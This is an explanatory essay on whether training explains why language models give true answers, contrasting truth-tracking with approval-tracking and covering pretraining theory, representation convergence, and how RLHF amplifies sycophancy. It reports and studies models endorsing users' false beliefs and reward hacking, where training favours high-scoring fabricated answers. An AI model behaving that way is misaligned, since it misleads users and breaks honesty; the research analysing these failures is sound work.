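# Does Training Explain Why AI Systems Get Things Right?

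## What it means for training to explain a system's reliability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output scores better by some standard. On many kinds of questions, most of a trained model's answers are true. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy disagree about how far training explains this reliability. They also disagree about whether such an explanation would show that the answers depend on how things are, or only that they depend on what people have written and approved.

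A student tells a model that she is studying for an astronomy exam and asks for search terms on her textbook's statement that sunspots increase every hundred years. The model lists some terms and adds that the cycle lasts about eleven years. This answer could be correct for quite different reasons. Perhaps the model would have given a different figure if the Sun's cycle were different. Perhaps the people who rated earlier versions of the model liked replies that corrected students. Perhaps the model contradicts most statements presented this way, and this one happened to be false.

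The student's request follows a template from *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which put false statements to seven models in five languages. When asked for study resources or academic papers, the models objected to the false statement 65.3% of the time. Most of them objected more often when asked outright whether the same statement was true (two models in the Qwen family showed little gap). They also objected less to a statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. A statement's source doesn't change whether it is true, so something besides the facts was affecting the answers.

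### Reliability, truth-tracking and approval-tracking

A system is *reliable* over a range of questions when most of its answers to them are true, or most of the inferences it draws about them are sound. A model can therefore be reliable about capital cities and unreliable about legal citations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Reliabilism* similarly calls a way of forming beliefs reliable when it yields a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Reliability is a fact about the actual record. Schechter (2018) points out in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?* that calling people reliable is a claim about the attitudes they have, not about how well those attitudes would match the facts if the facts were different.

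*Truth-tracking* is about exactly that further matter. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In the summary of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophical Explanations*, a person S knows a proposition p only if p is true, S believes it, and two conditionals hold:

- If p were not true, S would not believe it.
- If p were true, S would believe it.

When applied to a model, "belief" is loose shorthand here for whatever internal states guide its answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conditionals variance and adherence and gives an example of each failing. Smith reads tea leaves and correctly concludes that the cat is on the mat. She would have believed this wherever the cat was, so variance fails. Jones believes that it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt. If Johnson had worn red on a Friday, Jones would have got the day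 wrong, so adherence fails. Jones could also be reliable without tracking. If Johnson happens to wear green on every Friday and on no other day, Jones is never wrong about Fridays, even though his beliefs still depend on the shirt.

Applied to models, this means that a system tracks the truth over a range of questions when its answers would differ if the truth differed (the variance condition), and would stay the same if only other things changed, such as the user's opinion or the source named in the prompt. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that once training has fixed the weights, a later change in the world cannot affect the output unless the system has some live route to it, such as a search tool. A model without tools can meet the variance condition only through its history. If the sunspot cycle lasted nine years, for example, astronomers would have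 written "nine", and the model would have learnt from what they wrote. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a weaker sense than Nozick, for patterned support that makes some successes more likely than others to survive checks and changes of circumstance. Here the term has the stronger, Nozick-style sense.

The variance test needs a separate adjustment for mathematics. Seven plus five could not have been anything but twelve, so no one could hold that belief in a situation where it was false. Schechter notes that beliefs in necessary truths pass the test automatically, which makes it useless for them. A tester can instead change the numbers in the problem and check whether the answer changes to match.

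Philosophers have also found cases where someone seems to know something even though variance fails. Smith sees a man who is six foot ten and believes he is at least six feet tall. Surely she knows this, yet she might well have believed it even if he were half an inch under six feet. Some philosophers therefore prefer a condition called safety, on which p would be true if S were to believe it. This dispute over what knowledge requires can stay open here, because the question about models is what their answers depend on, not whether those answers count as knowledge.

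*Approval-tracking* means giving answers that depend on what a rater or user would endorse, whether or not those answers are true. Its best-known form is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. Researchers can test for it by changing only the opinion in the prompt while the correct answer stays the same. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared answers to the same questions before and after the user stated a wrong belief. All three models gave some wrong answers that matched the user's belief, and only Doubao with its reasoning mode on kept its share of correct answers nearly unchanged. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong suggestion, with a reason for it, to probability problems. Average performance fell by a relative 7%, 11% or 34%, depending on how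 the prompt presented the suggestion.

These results establish that the user's opinion has some influence on the models' answers, but not that it is the only influence. The models kept roughly nine-tenths of their performance on the probability problems in the two milder versions. A shift towards the user's opinion also isn't always approval-tracking, because a stated opinion is sometimes evidence, and a person unsure of a sum might reasonably give it some weight too.

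### What each stage of training scores and changes

Training is a kind of selection, in the broad sense of any process that keeps or strengthens what scores well by some standard and drops or weakens the rest. Every stage of training changes the model's weights, but what gets scored differs from stage to stage.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. These adjustments improve the model's fit to the text, whether or not the text is true. The result is not yet a system that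 answers questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model at this stage that responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because one usually follows another in its training data.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes *supervised fine-tuning* as the same next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses. The model now scores well by matching demonstrations of how to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 such prompts and a team of 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

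*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses people's judgements of the model's own output. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Then they adjusted the language model's weights to make answers with a high predicted preference more probable. In current practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and developers repeat the cycle as they collect new comparisons. A model's *base policy* is its distribution over answers before a given round of reward training. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights straight from the comparisons.

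RLHF scores responses by predicted approval. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Facts affect the scores only through what those people know, look up or fail to notice. This can still make a model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. But it sometimes failed to notice that a request rested on a false premise, which the student's model got right.

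*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, whether code passes its tests, or whether an agent found a particular fact, and training adjusts the weights to make passing answers more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes RLVR as a method for tasks that demand factual correctness. It removes raters' tastes from the score, but a program can only check what someone has given it the means to check. For a question about sunspots, it can compare the model's answer with one that a person stored beforehand, but it cannot observe the Sun.

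So the model that corrected the student has probably gone through several rounds of selection, each by its own standard, and none of those standards is simply truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think such a model might still track the truth, because we can't infer how a system works from what its training aimed at. Tracking the truth might be a good way to predict text, or to please people who know the answer. Whether training actually produces models that work this way is an empirical question.

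### Where the two kinds of tracker part

Suppose a rater knows the capital cities but has learned the textbook's error about sunspots. A model has to affirm or deny four statements, and she marks its answers.

| Statement | True? | Does the rater endorse it? | A truth-tracker | An approval-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Affirms | Affirms |
| Beijing is the capital of Japan | No | No | Denies | Denies |
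| Sunspots increase about every eleven years | Yes | No | Affirms | Denies |
| Sunspots increase every hundred years | No | Yes | Denies | Affirms |

The two systems give the same answers about the capitals, and both get full marks whether they are graded on truth or on approval. But they give opposite answers about sunspots, where the rater is wrong, and the rater prefers the false answers.

The same holds for larger sets of questions. Let *e* be the share of questions on which raters are wrong. A perfect truth-tracker wins approval on a share 1 − *e* of the questions, and a perfect approval-tracker is right on the same share. If *e* is 3%, the approval-tracker gives 97 true answers in 100, which most people would call reliable. The two systems differ only on the other three, where training on approval favours the approval-tracker. If the raters make no mistakes on the training questions,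 the two systems score the same, and something other than the score must determine which kind of system training produces.

Good raters also make the approval-tracker hard to detect. If Japan had a different capital, a well-informed rater would know, and the approval-tracker's answer would change with her opinion, so it would pass the variance test indirectly. Only questions on which truth and the rater's opinion differ can separate the two systems. These are hard to collect, because a researcher who wants to mark answers with confidence will choose settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a closely related problem with datasets for finding beliefs inside models: among claims settled enough to use, being true coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners, or being accepted by the scientific community.

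### How a mechanism works and how it came about

People's reliability needs explaining too. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter separates two questions about any reliable mechanism of thought. The *operational question* is how the mechanism works such that it is reliable. The *etiological question* is how we came to have a reliable one. For vision, an operational answer would describe how the eyes and brain turn light into true beliefs about the surroundings, and an etiological answer would explain how creatures came to have eyes that do this. For deductive reasoning, Schechter thinks the operational answer is short: people apply rules of inference that never lead from truth to falsehood. The etiological question is harder, and he sketches an answer based on natural selection.

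For a language model, an operational answer would describe the computation that leads from the student's message to "eleven". Researchers with access to a model can inspect every weight, but they still don't understand most of the algorithms those weights carry out. Training is a proposed answer to the etiological question of how the model came to have weights that produce mostly true answers. It could be a good answer even if nobody ever worked out the computation.

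Schechter argues that explaining why people use the particular rules they do would not explain why they use *reliable* rules, even though those rules are necessarily reliable. His later paper compares this to a coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row. Someone could explain how each toss landed from the motion of the coin and the air currents, and it would still be puzzling that all of them came up heads.

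Someone could trace a thousand of a model's correct answers to the passages behind them, such as an answer about sunspots to an astronomy page and answers about capitals to an atlas. That would account for each answer but not explain why the answers were so often true. A full explanation must also connect the standard training uses to select answers with the truth. For example, people may mostly write what is true, raters may mostly know the answer, or a checking program may reject wrong proofs. Justin Clarke-Doane does not accept this requirement for necessary truths. He holds that it is enough to show that we would not have held our beliefs if they were false, and that they could not easily have been false. Schechter replies that both conditions concern other possible circumstances, while what needs explaining is why belief and truth match in the actual ones. The requirement seems hard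 to avoid for a model's answers about sunspots, since the sunspot cycle could have been different and the textbook did get it wrong.

Two questions remain about any trained system. The first is whether the link between truth and the standards used in training is strong enough to explain its record of correct answers, or whether some of that record has other sources. The second is what the explanation shows, especially whether it gives any reason to expect true answers where raters are mistaken or no one can check.

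## The view that predicting text selects for tracking the world

Text depends on the world. A match report names one team as the winner because that team won, and a diary mentions umbrellas more often on wet days. Anyone guessing the next word of the match report would do better if they knew the result. On one view, pretraining tends to produce models that keep track of the state of the world, because doing so improves their predictions and pretraining strengthens whatever improves prediction.

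Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious form of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Events in the world produce photographs and lead people to write captions, so a model that learns the statistics of either has to learn something about the events. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, from which a model gradually recovers what is outside.

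Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, suggest how predicting text could select for tracking the world. A model has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so training has to compress the text, and one good way to do that is to recover the process that produced it. They call this speculation, because there are many other ways to compress text. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Yet a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could read off the whole board position. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the predictions depend on those activations, though philosophers can still dispute whether the activations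 are *about* a board.

Othello is a favourable case, though, because the model had more than a million training examples and the board has only 64 squares, each black, white or empty. Yildirim and Paul found the evidence from ordinary language much weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours in language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive. Yildirim and Paul also asked GPT-4, in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. That model is old, but the example shows how a system can answer correctly from familiar phrasing rather than from a representation of balls and boxes.

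### Tracking the truth as a means

Some sceptics think that no such evidence could matter, because a language model only predicts sequences and so can't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein deny that a system's training target settles how it works, and they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, whatever they believed. People still track the truth, at least in some areas and some of the time, presumably because it helps to know where the food and the cliffs are. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

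Herrmann and Levinstein call people's grasp of truth a by-product of evolution, which may understate their point. If tracking the truth improves a model's predictions, training strengthens that ability for that reason, just as it strengthens a grasp of grammar.

The argument removes an objection, but it doesn't show that any model tracks the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no model has anything like beliefs. The comparison with people also suggests a limit. Selection for reproduction explains true beliefs about cliffs much better than true beliefs about distant galaxies, which didn't affect how many descendants anyone had. For a language model, the explanation would similarly depend on which truths affect text.

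### What the best possible predictor keeps apart

Dalla Riva (2026) answers this question with a theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. To illustrate it, suppose that half the villages in a region have a clean well and the other half have a contaminated one. These are two *world states*, each with probability one half. Each possible next token has a probability given the world state and the preceding text (the context). After the question "Is the well safe?" in a guidebook, for example, the next word might be "yes" with probability 0.9 if the well is clean and 0.1 if it is contaminated.

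An *encoding* gives each state a code. If the two states share a code, the encoding has merged them and the model has to treat them alike. Otherwise, the model can respond to them differently. A language model never encounters the well, so in practice it can only encode the evidence about the well in the text it receives.

The model then predicts the next token from the code and the context. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In bits, certainty in the right token costs nothing and a probability of one half costs 1. Dalla Riva works out the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with a given encoding. The best strategy is to average the probabilities over the merged states, giving more weight to the more common ones. The resulting loss has two parts:

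> lowest loss = *H*(next token, given context and state) + average over contexts of Σ π(*x*) · JS(*x*)

The first part is an entropy floor, the uncertainty about the guidebook's next word that would remain even for someone who knew the condition of every well. No encoding can reduce it. The second part is the extra loss from merging states. Here π(*x*) is the probability that the state has code *x*, and JS(*x*) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the states that share that code, which measures how far their next-token probabilities lie from the group's average. JS(*x*) is zero exactly when all those states give the same probabilities, so an encoding reaches the floor if and only if it merges no states that the training text separates.

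Here is the arithmetic for the wells, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible next words:

| Probability of "yes" if clean | Probability of "yes" if contaminated | Loss with states kept apart | Loss with states merged | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.675 bits | 0.722 bits | 0.047 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |

In the first row, a model that merges the wells can do no better than a coin toss, which adds 0.531 bits to its loss every time the question comes up. Training can therefore reduce the loss by separating them. In the last row, the writers can't taste the contamination and call nearly every well safe. Because they share this error, merging the two states no longer adds to the loss. If the rest of the training text doesn't differ between the two kinds of village either, nothing in pretraining selects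 for the truth about the wells.

All of this concerns the optimum. The theorem doesn't establish that real training, which adjusts the weights in small steps by gradient descent, reaches the optimum or gets close to it. Dalla Riva proves that, with enough data, a learner that nearly minimises an idealised version of the loss will probably learn an encoding that separates the right states. But the amount of data it needs depends on the number of possible encodings, and there are about 52 trillion ways to group just 20 states. Dalla Riva considers the bound mainly conceptual.

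The theorem also applies better to some facts than to others. The wells differ from village to village, so a single model has to deal with both states. The length of the sunspot cycle is the same behind every passage, so a model can predict those passages very well by learning what people write about sunspots, without encoding any alternative length. Its answer still depends on the Sun, but only through what astronomers wrote. For facts like this one, training to predict well pushes the model to match what writers say, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

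### Where the pressure gives out

Dalla Riva derives two ways in which a model could fail even though its training went well. One is that the model drops distinctions that improve its predictions too little. Suppose that training favors simple encodings as well as accurate ones, with a penalty of β for each extra bit of information in the encoding. The model then keeps two states apart only if the excess this avoids is greater than β times the information needed to say which state obtains. For two equally likely states, that information is 1 bit. If β is 0.1, the model keeps the wells apart in the first row of the table, where doing so avoids an excess of 0.531 bits, and merges them in the second, where the figure is 0.047 bits. The excess avoided is also an average over all contexts, so distinctions that matter in only a few kinds of text are among the first the model drops. Dalla Riva offers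 this penalty as an explicit model of simplicity pressure and doesn't claim that gradient descent follows it.

The other failure occurs when people ask a model questions that its training text didn't cover. If distinguishing two states doesn't help predict the text, the simplest optimal encoding merges them. The model will then have a positive excess loss on any question whose answer differs between the two states, however well it did in training. Two models with equally good training losses can also give different answers to such a question, because the training data don't favour either answer. On Dalla Riva's account, a better prompt can't fix this, because prompting only selects among distinctions that the fixed weights can already make.

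Dalla Riva tested these results with a very small transformer and texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages. The languages served as the "world states". In cases small enough to calculate exactly, the excess loss matched the formula, as it must if the proof is right. Models trained on English, French and German had higher losses on Italian and Finnish, and higher losses still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. Their predictions also disagreed with each other more. This fits the second failure, but unfamiliar text should be harder to predict under almost any theory. Language also affects every word of a text, so it is about the easiest state of the world for a predictor to detect.

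In a more informative experiment, Dalla Riva trained small models on code in the programming language Lisp, varying how much of it still had its brackets. Nobody labelled any of the code as valid or invalid. Dalla Riva then measured how much better each model predicted properly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. So predicting text made these models sensitive to a structural property that was never itself the training target. Dalla Riva expects this to work less well for properties such as the validity of a proof, which may barely affect the next token, but thinks later stages of training could add the missing pressure to track them.

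### One task or many

The theorem grew out of a dispute about perception. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful action, and that such perceptions generally don't match the structure of the world. Hoffman compares them to the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful partly because they hide the circuitry.

*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes a later proof of this kind by Prakash and colleagues. In this proof, two kinds of animal compete in a series of encounters. The truth-first animal uses its senses to build the most likely model of the world, while the fitness-first animal uses them only to get the highest payoff. The result is that the fitness-first animal always drives the other to extinction.

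Selection can favor animals that miss real differences in the world. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of water, because it dies of thirst with too little and drowns with too much. If its only decision is whether to approach, low and high water call for the same response, and any effort it spends telling them apart is wasted. But if it also has to decide whether to dig for water or climb to safety, it does badly unless it can tell low water from high.

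This is the reply from many tasks. According to Dalla Riva, Berke and colleagues (2022) showed in simulations that selection on many tasks reverses Hoffman's result. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives the general theory: if any tasks that come up with positive probability distinguish two states, the best encoding has to separate them. (As of its first version, *Between Interface and Truth* was a preprint without peer review.)

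The reply works only if one fixed encoding serves all the tasks. An animal that could rebuild its senses for each decision would need to perceive only what that decision required. A language model normally has a fixed encoding, because it uses the same weights to predict text in match reports, recipes and legal contracts. But if a developer adapts the weights separately for each task, Hoffman's result applies to each adapted version.

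Both sides accept that selection preserves the distinctions that affect the payoff and has no effect on the rest. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* separates cases where an animal needs a true model to do well from cases where a shortcut is enough, and asks which of them the proof describes. The strongest point in favor of this view of pretraining is therefore the variety of text, since shortcuts that work for one kind of text will often fail for another. But adding more tasks does not help if none of them rewards telling the relevant states apart.

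### Whether different models end up alike

Huh and colleagues propose that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis. If many tasks leave only a few good representations, capable models should come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

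Their main measure compares which items two models place close together. They give a set of pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model. If three of a picture's ten neighbours match those of its caption, the overlap for that item is 0.3, and the score is the average overlap across all items. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text had higher overlap with vision models, including those trained without any text. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

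Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can produce part of this pattern. On some measures, wide models, which represent each item with many numbers, look similar even when they have nothing in common. Deep models have more layers, which makes a chance match more likely because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced.

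They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on linear CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They present this "Aristotelian" hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all the distances would also agree on neighbours.

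Later work suggests the retreat is larger. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues implies that models agree on the distances between items, which their neighbour measure doesn't test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required models to agree on how similar two items are as well as on which items are related. At one strict setting, only about 5% of the agreement remained.

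Two papers also question whether agreement between models shows that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues' derivation assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations, so that no information is lost. Captions leave out a great deal, and Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. The shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the neighbour overlap, but it can't rule out a shared bias, such as one in what people choose to photograph and describe.

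Dalla Riva sees the theorem as resolving the tension between the two hypotheses, since the simplest optimal encodings for the same training text must merge exactly the same states but can place the rest at different distances. The theorem doesn't fully explain what Gröger and colleagues measured, though, because two models could separate the same states and still differ in which ones are neighbours. Dalla Riva proves that learned distances match the target only in a restricted linear case.

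The surviving result supports the view. A language model that has never processed an image groups captions somewhat as a vision model groups the pictures, most likely because both depend on what is in the pictures. But captions mostly describe things that anyone can see, and people are rarely wrong about those. This kind of agreement is poor evidence that models are right about questions that most writers get wrong, because models trained on the same mistakes would agree too.

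### Text that repeats people's mistakes

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a false sentence as its author did. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists imitating web text among the techniques that may lead to untruthful systems. Its example is GPT-3, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with a misconceptions benchmark of 817 questions. The best model they tried answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most language tasks at the time. Lin and colleagues point out that this reversal is to be expected if models learn false answers from their training text, because a better predictor reproduces the text's errors more faithfully.

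These figures describe models from 2021 and aren't a guide to current ones. InstructGPT did much better on the same benchmark a year later, and the 2026 *Pushback in a Haystack* tests found models that sometimes correct falsehoods, but not reliably. Companies train such models on much more than text prediction before releasing them, so these results can't show how much of the correcting comes from pretraining.

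A defender of the view can accept all of this and still hold that prediction selects for tracking the world. In the region where guidebooks call nearly every well safe, one context in a hundred might come from a laboratory report, where the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 for clean wells and 0.1 for contaminated ones. Merging the two kinds of well would then add 0.531 bits of loss in those contexts, or about 0.005 bits on average across all contexts, so the best possible predictor keeps them apart. It still predicts "yes" in the guidebooks, because that word usually comes next there. Such a model would encode the truth about a well and still repeat the common error whenever its prompt resembled a guidebook.

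GPT-3 showed some sign of this. Evans and colleagues report that prompting it to answer accurately went a significant way towards making it truthful, although it still repeated some misconceptions. The prompt can't have taught the model much about the subjects of the questions, so the better answers must have drawn on something it had learned in pretraining. How often this happens depends on how much text gets the matter right and on whether training preserves a distinction that improves prediction so little. A model could also learn from indirect evidence, not just from the reports of people who know better. If contaminated wells make people ill, parish registers and letters home will differ between the villages even if every guidebook is wrong about the wells. Telling the wells apart would be no help at all in prediction only if the contamination left no trace in any text.

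## The view that human feedback selects for approval

A model that has learnt both the guidebook claims and the laboratory findings about a well can give a traveller either answer. RLHF makes the model more likely to give the answer that the reward model predicts raters would prefer. On one view, human feedback therefore selects for approval, and selects for truth only when raters prefer the true answer.

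The case for this view starts with the reasons a rater might prefer a false answer to a true one. If she believes the guidebook, she will mark the laboratory's answer down. If she knows nothing about the well, she has to judge the answers by how they read, and a confident false one may read better. Even if she knows the facts, she may prefer the answer that is kinder to the person asking. In each case training strengthens the answer she picked, without anyone testing the water.

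Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) generalise this argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Developers want truthful and helpful answers, but they train on a simpler score that stands in for these qualities. Very different answers can get the same score. For example, a flawed judge might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers that are easy to produce, including some that the developers would reject if they understood them. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis covering many kinds of failure, and do not establish how large the effect is or when it favours falsehood. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) answer both questions for sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

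### How reward training changes a behaviour

Take a single prompt. Let π_base(*y*) be the probability that the base policy gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. RLHF looks for the new policy π with the highest value of

> average reward under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and β sets the optimisation pressure. The larger β is, the further training can move the model from its old behaviour to increase reward.

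The best policy is

> π\*(*y*) = π_base(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the base policy's answers. The proof takes one step. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into (1/β) log *Z* − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part is the same for every policy, and the penalty in the second part disappears only when π equals π\*. So the ideal form of RLHF doesn't invent new answers. It multiplies the probability of each answer the model already gives by a weight, *w* = e^(β*r*), and then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

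Now take any feature *g* of an answer. For sycophancy, *g* is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* under the new policy is the base policy's average of *g* times *w*, divided by its average of *w*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves

> change in the average of *g* = Cov(*g*, *w*) / average of *w*

because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the base policy's answers that show it tend to have higher weights. Truth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. It can only make a difference by affecting the reward.

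This has the form of the Price equation in evolutionary theory, although Shapira and colleagues don't make the comparison. In the Price equation, the change in a population's average trait is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. A further term, for offspring that differ from their parents, drops out here because reweighting doesn't change the answers themselves. As in evolution, we can't tell from the covariance why a trait goes with success. If raters like warm answers, and warm answers tend to agree with the user, agreement will spread even if no rater rewards it for its own sake.

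Suppose, for example, that the base policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, agreeing earns a reward of 1.0, correcting the claim earns 0.6, and β is 2. The weights are e^2.0 ≈ 7.39 for agreeing and e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 for correcting, so the average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 3.32 ≈ 4.54. The covariance for a yes-or-no feature is the share of responses with the feature, times the share without it, times the difference in their average weights, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.07 ≈ 0.85. Dividing by the average weight of 4.54 gives a rise of about 0.19, so agreement goes from 30% to about 49%.

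| Base policy agrees | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Agrees after training (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 16% |

In the second row the model is confident and almost always corrects the claim, whatever the user thinks, so training has very little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That seems right for moderate pressure, but strong enough pressure can still make the model agree often. In this example training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.4β), however low they were at first. The factor is about 2.2 at β = 2 and about 100 at β = 11.5, where a model that used to agree once in a hundred times would agree about half the time.

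The example also gives every agreeing answer the same reward. When rewards vary, the amount of pressure can affect the direction of the change as well as its size. Under weak pressure only the average rewards matter, but under strong pressure a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. In a case based on one in the paper's appendix, agreeing always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, earns 3, so corrections average only 0.3. Agreement then rises from 30% to about 34% at β = 0.5, but falls to about 7% at β = 2, because the excellent corrections outweigh the other answers. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high rewards could make agreement rise under strong pressure, even if corrections had the higher average reward.

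Best-of-*N* selection has much the same effect. The developer leaves the weights unchanged, samples *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger *N* works like a larger β. The best-of-*N* formula is exact, but the RLHF formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues accept that limited data and imperfect optimisation could alter the predicted effects.

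### How raters' preferences become rewards

The rewards themselves come from comparisons. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters' choices between two answers depend only on the difference in reward:

> probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Rearranging this formula shows that the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is log 1.5 ≈ 0.4, the same as in the worked example. So a fairly mild preference, which would be hard to spot in any single rater's work, is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 49%.

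Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create such a gap. Shapira and colleagues average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over these mixed pairs. They prove that, with unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If it is positive, weak optimisation will increase sycophancy. The average can be negative even when raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs, if they strongly favour the correcting answer in a few. Where raters' choices don't fit the model, the conclusion still holds if their bias is large compared with the misfit.

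Raters who like agreement will reward a model for telling one user that a policy works and another that it fails, if that is what each user believes. Because this bias favours agreement rather than a particular opinion, collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove it.

Raters may reward agreement with a false belief because they find it more supportive or polite, even when they don't share the belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but don't test, that reward models will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, since those people would be judging corrections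 to their own beliefs.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy. The company attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals in training, which Shapira and colleagues read as consistent with their mechanism. A developer's explanation of its own mistake is useful evidence, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The 2026 tests of Chinese models showed that the problem persists, but tests of finished products can't show which stage of training causes it. To find that out, researchers need to examine the rewards or compare the same model before and after a given stage.

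### What reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues examined the rewards directly. They took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, either by suggesting a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or by challenging the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses from one model, half with instructions to support the user's view and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion weights, scored every response.

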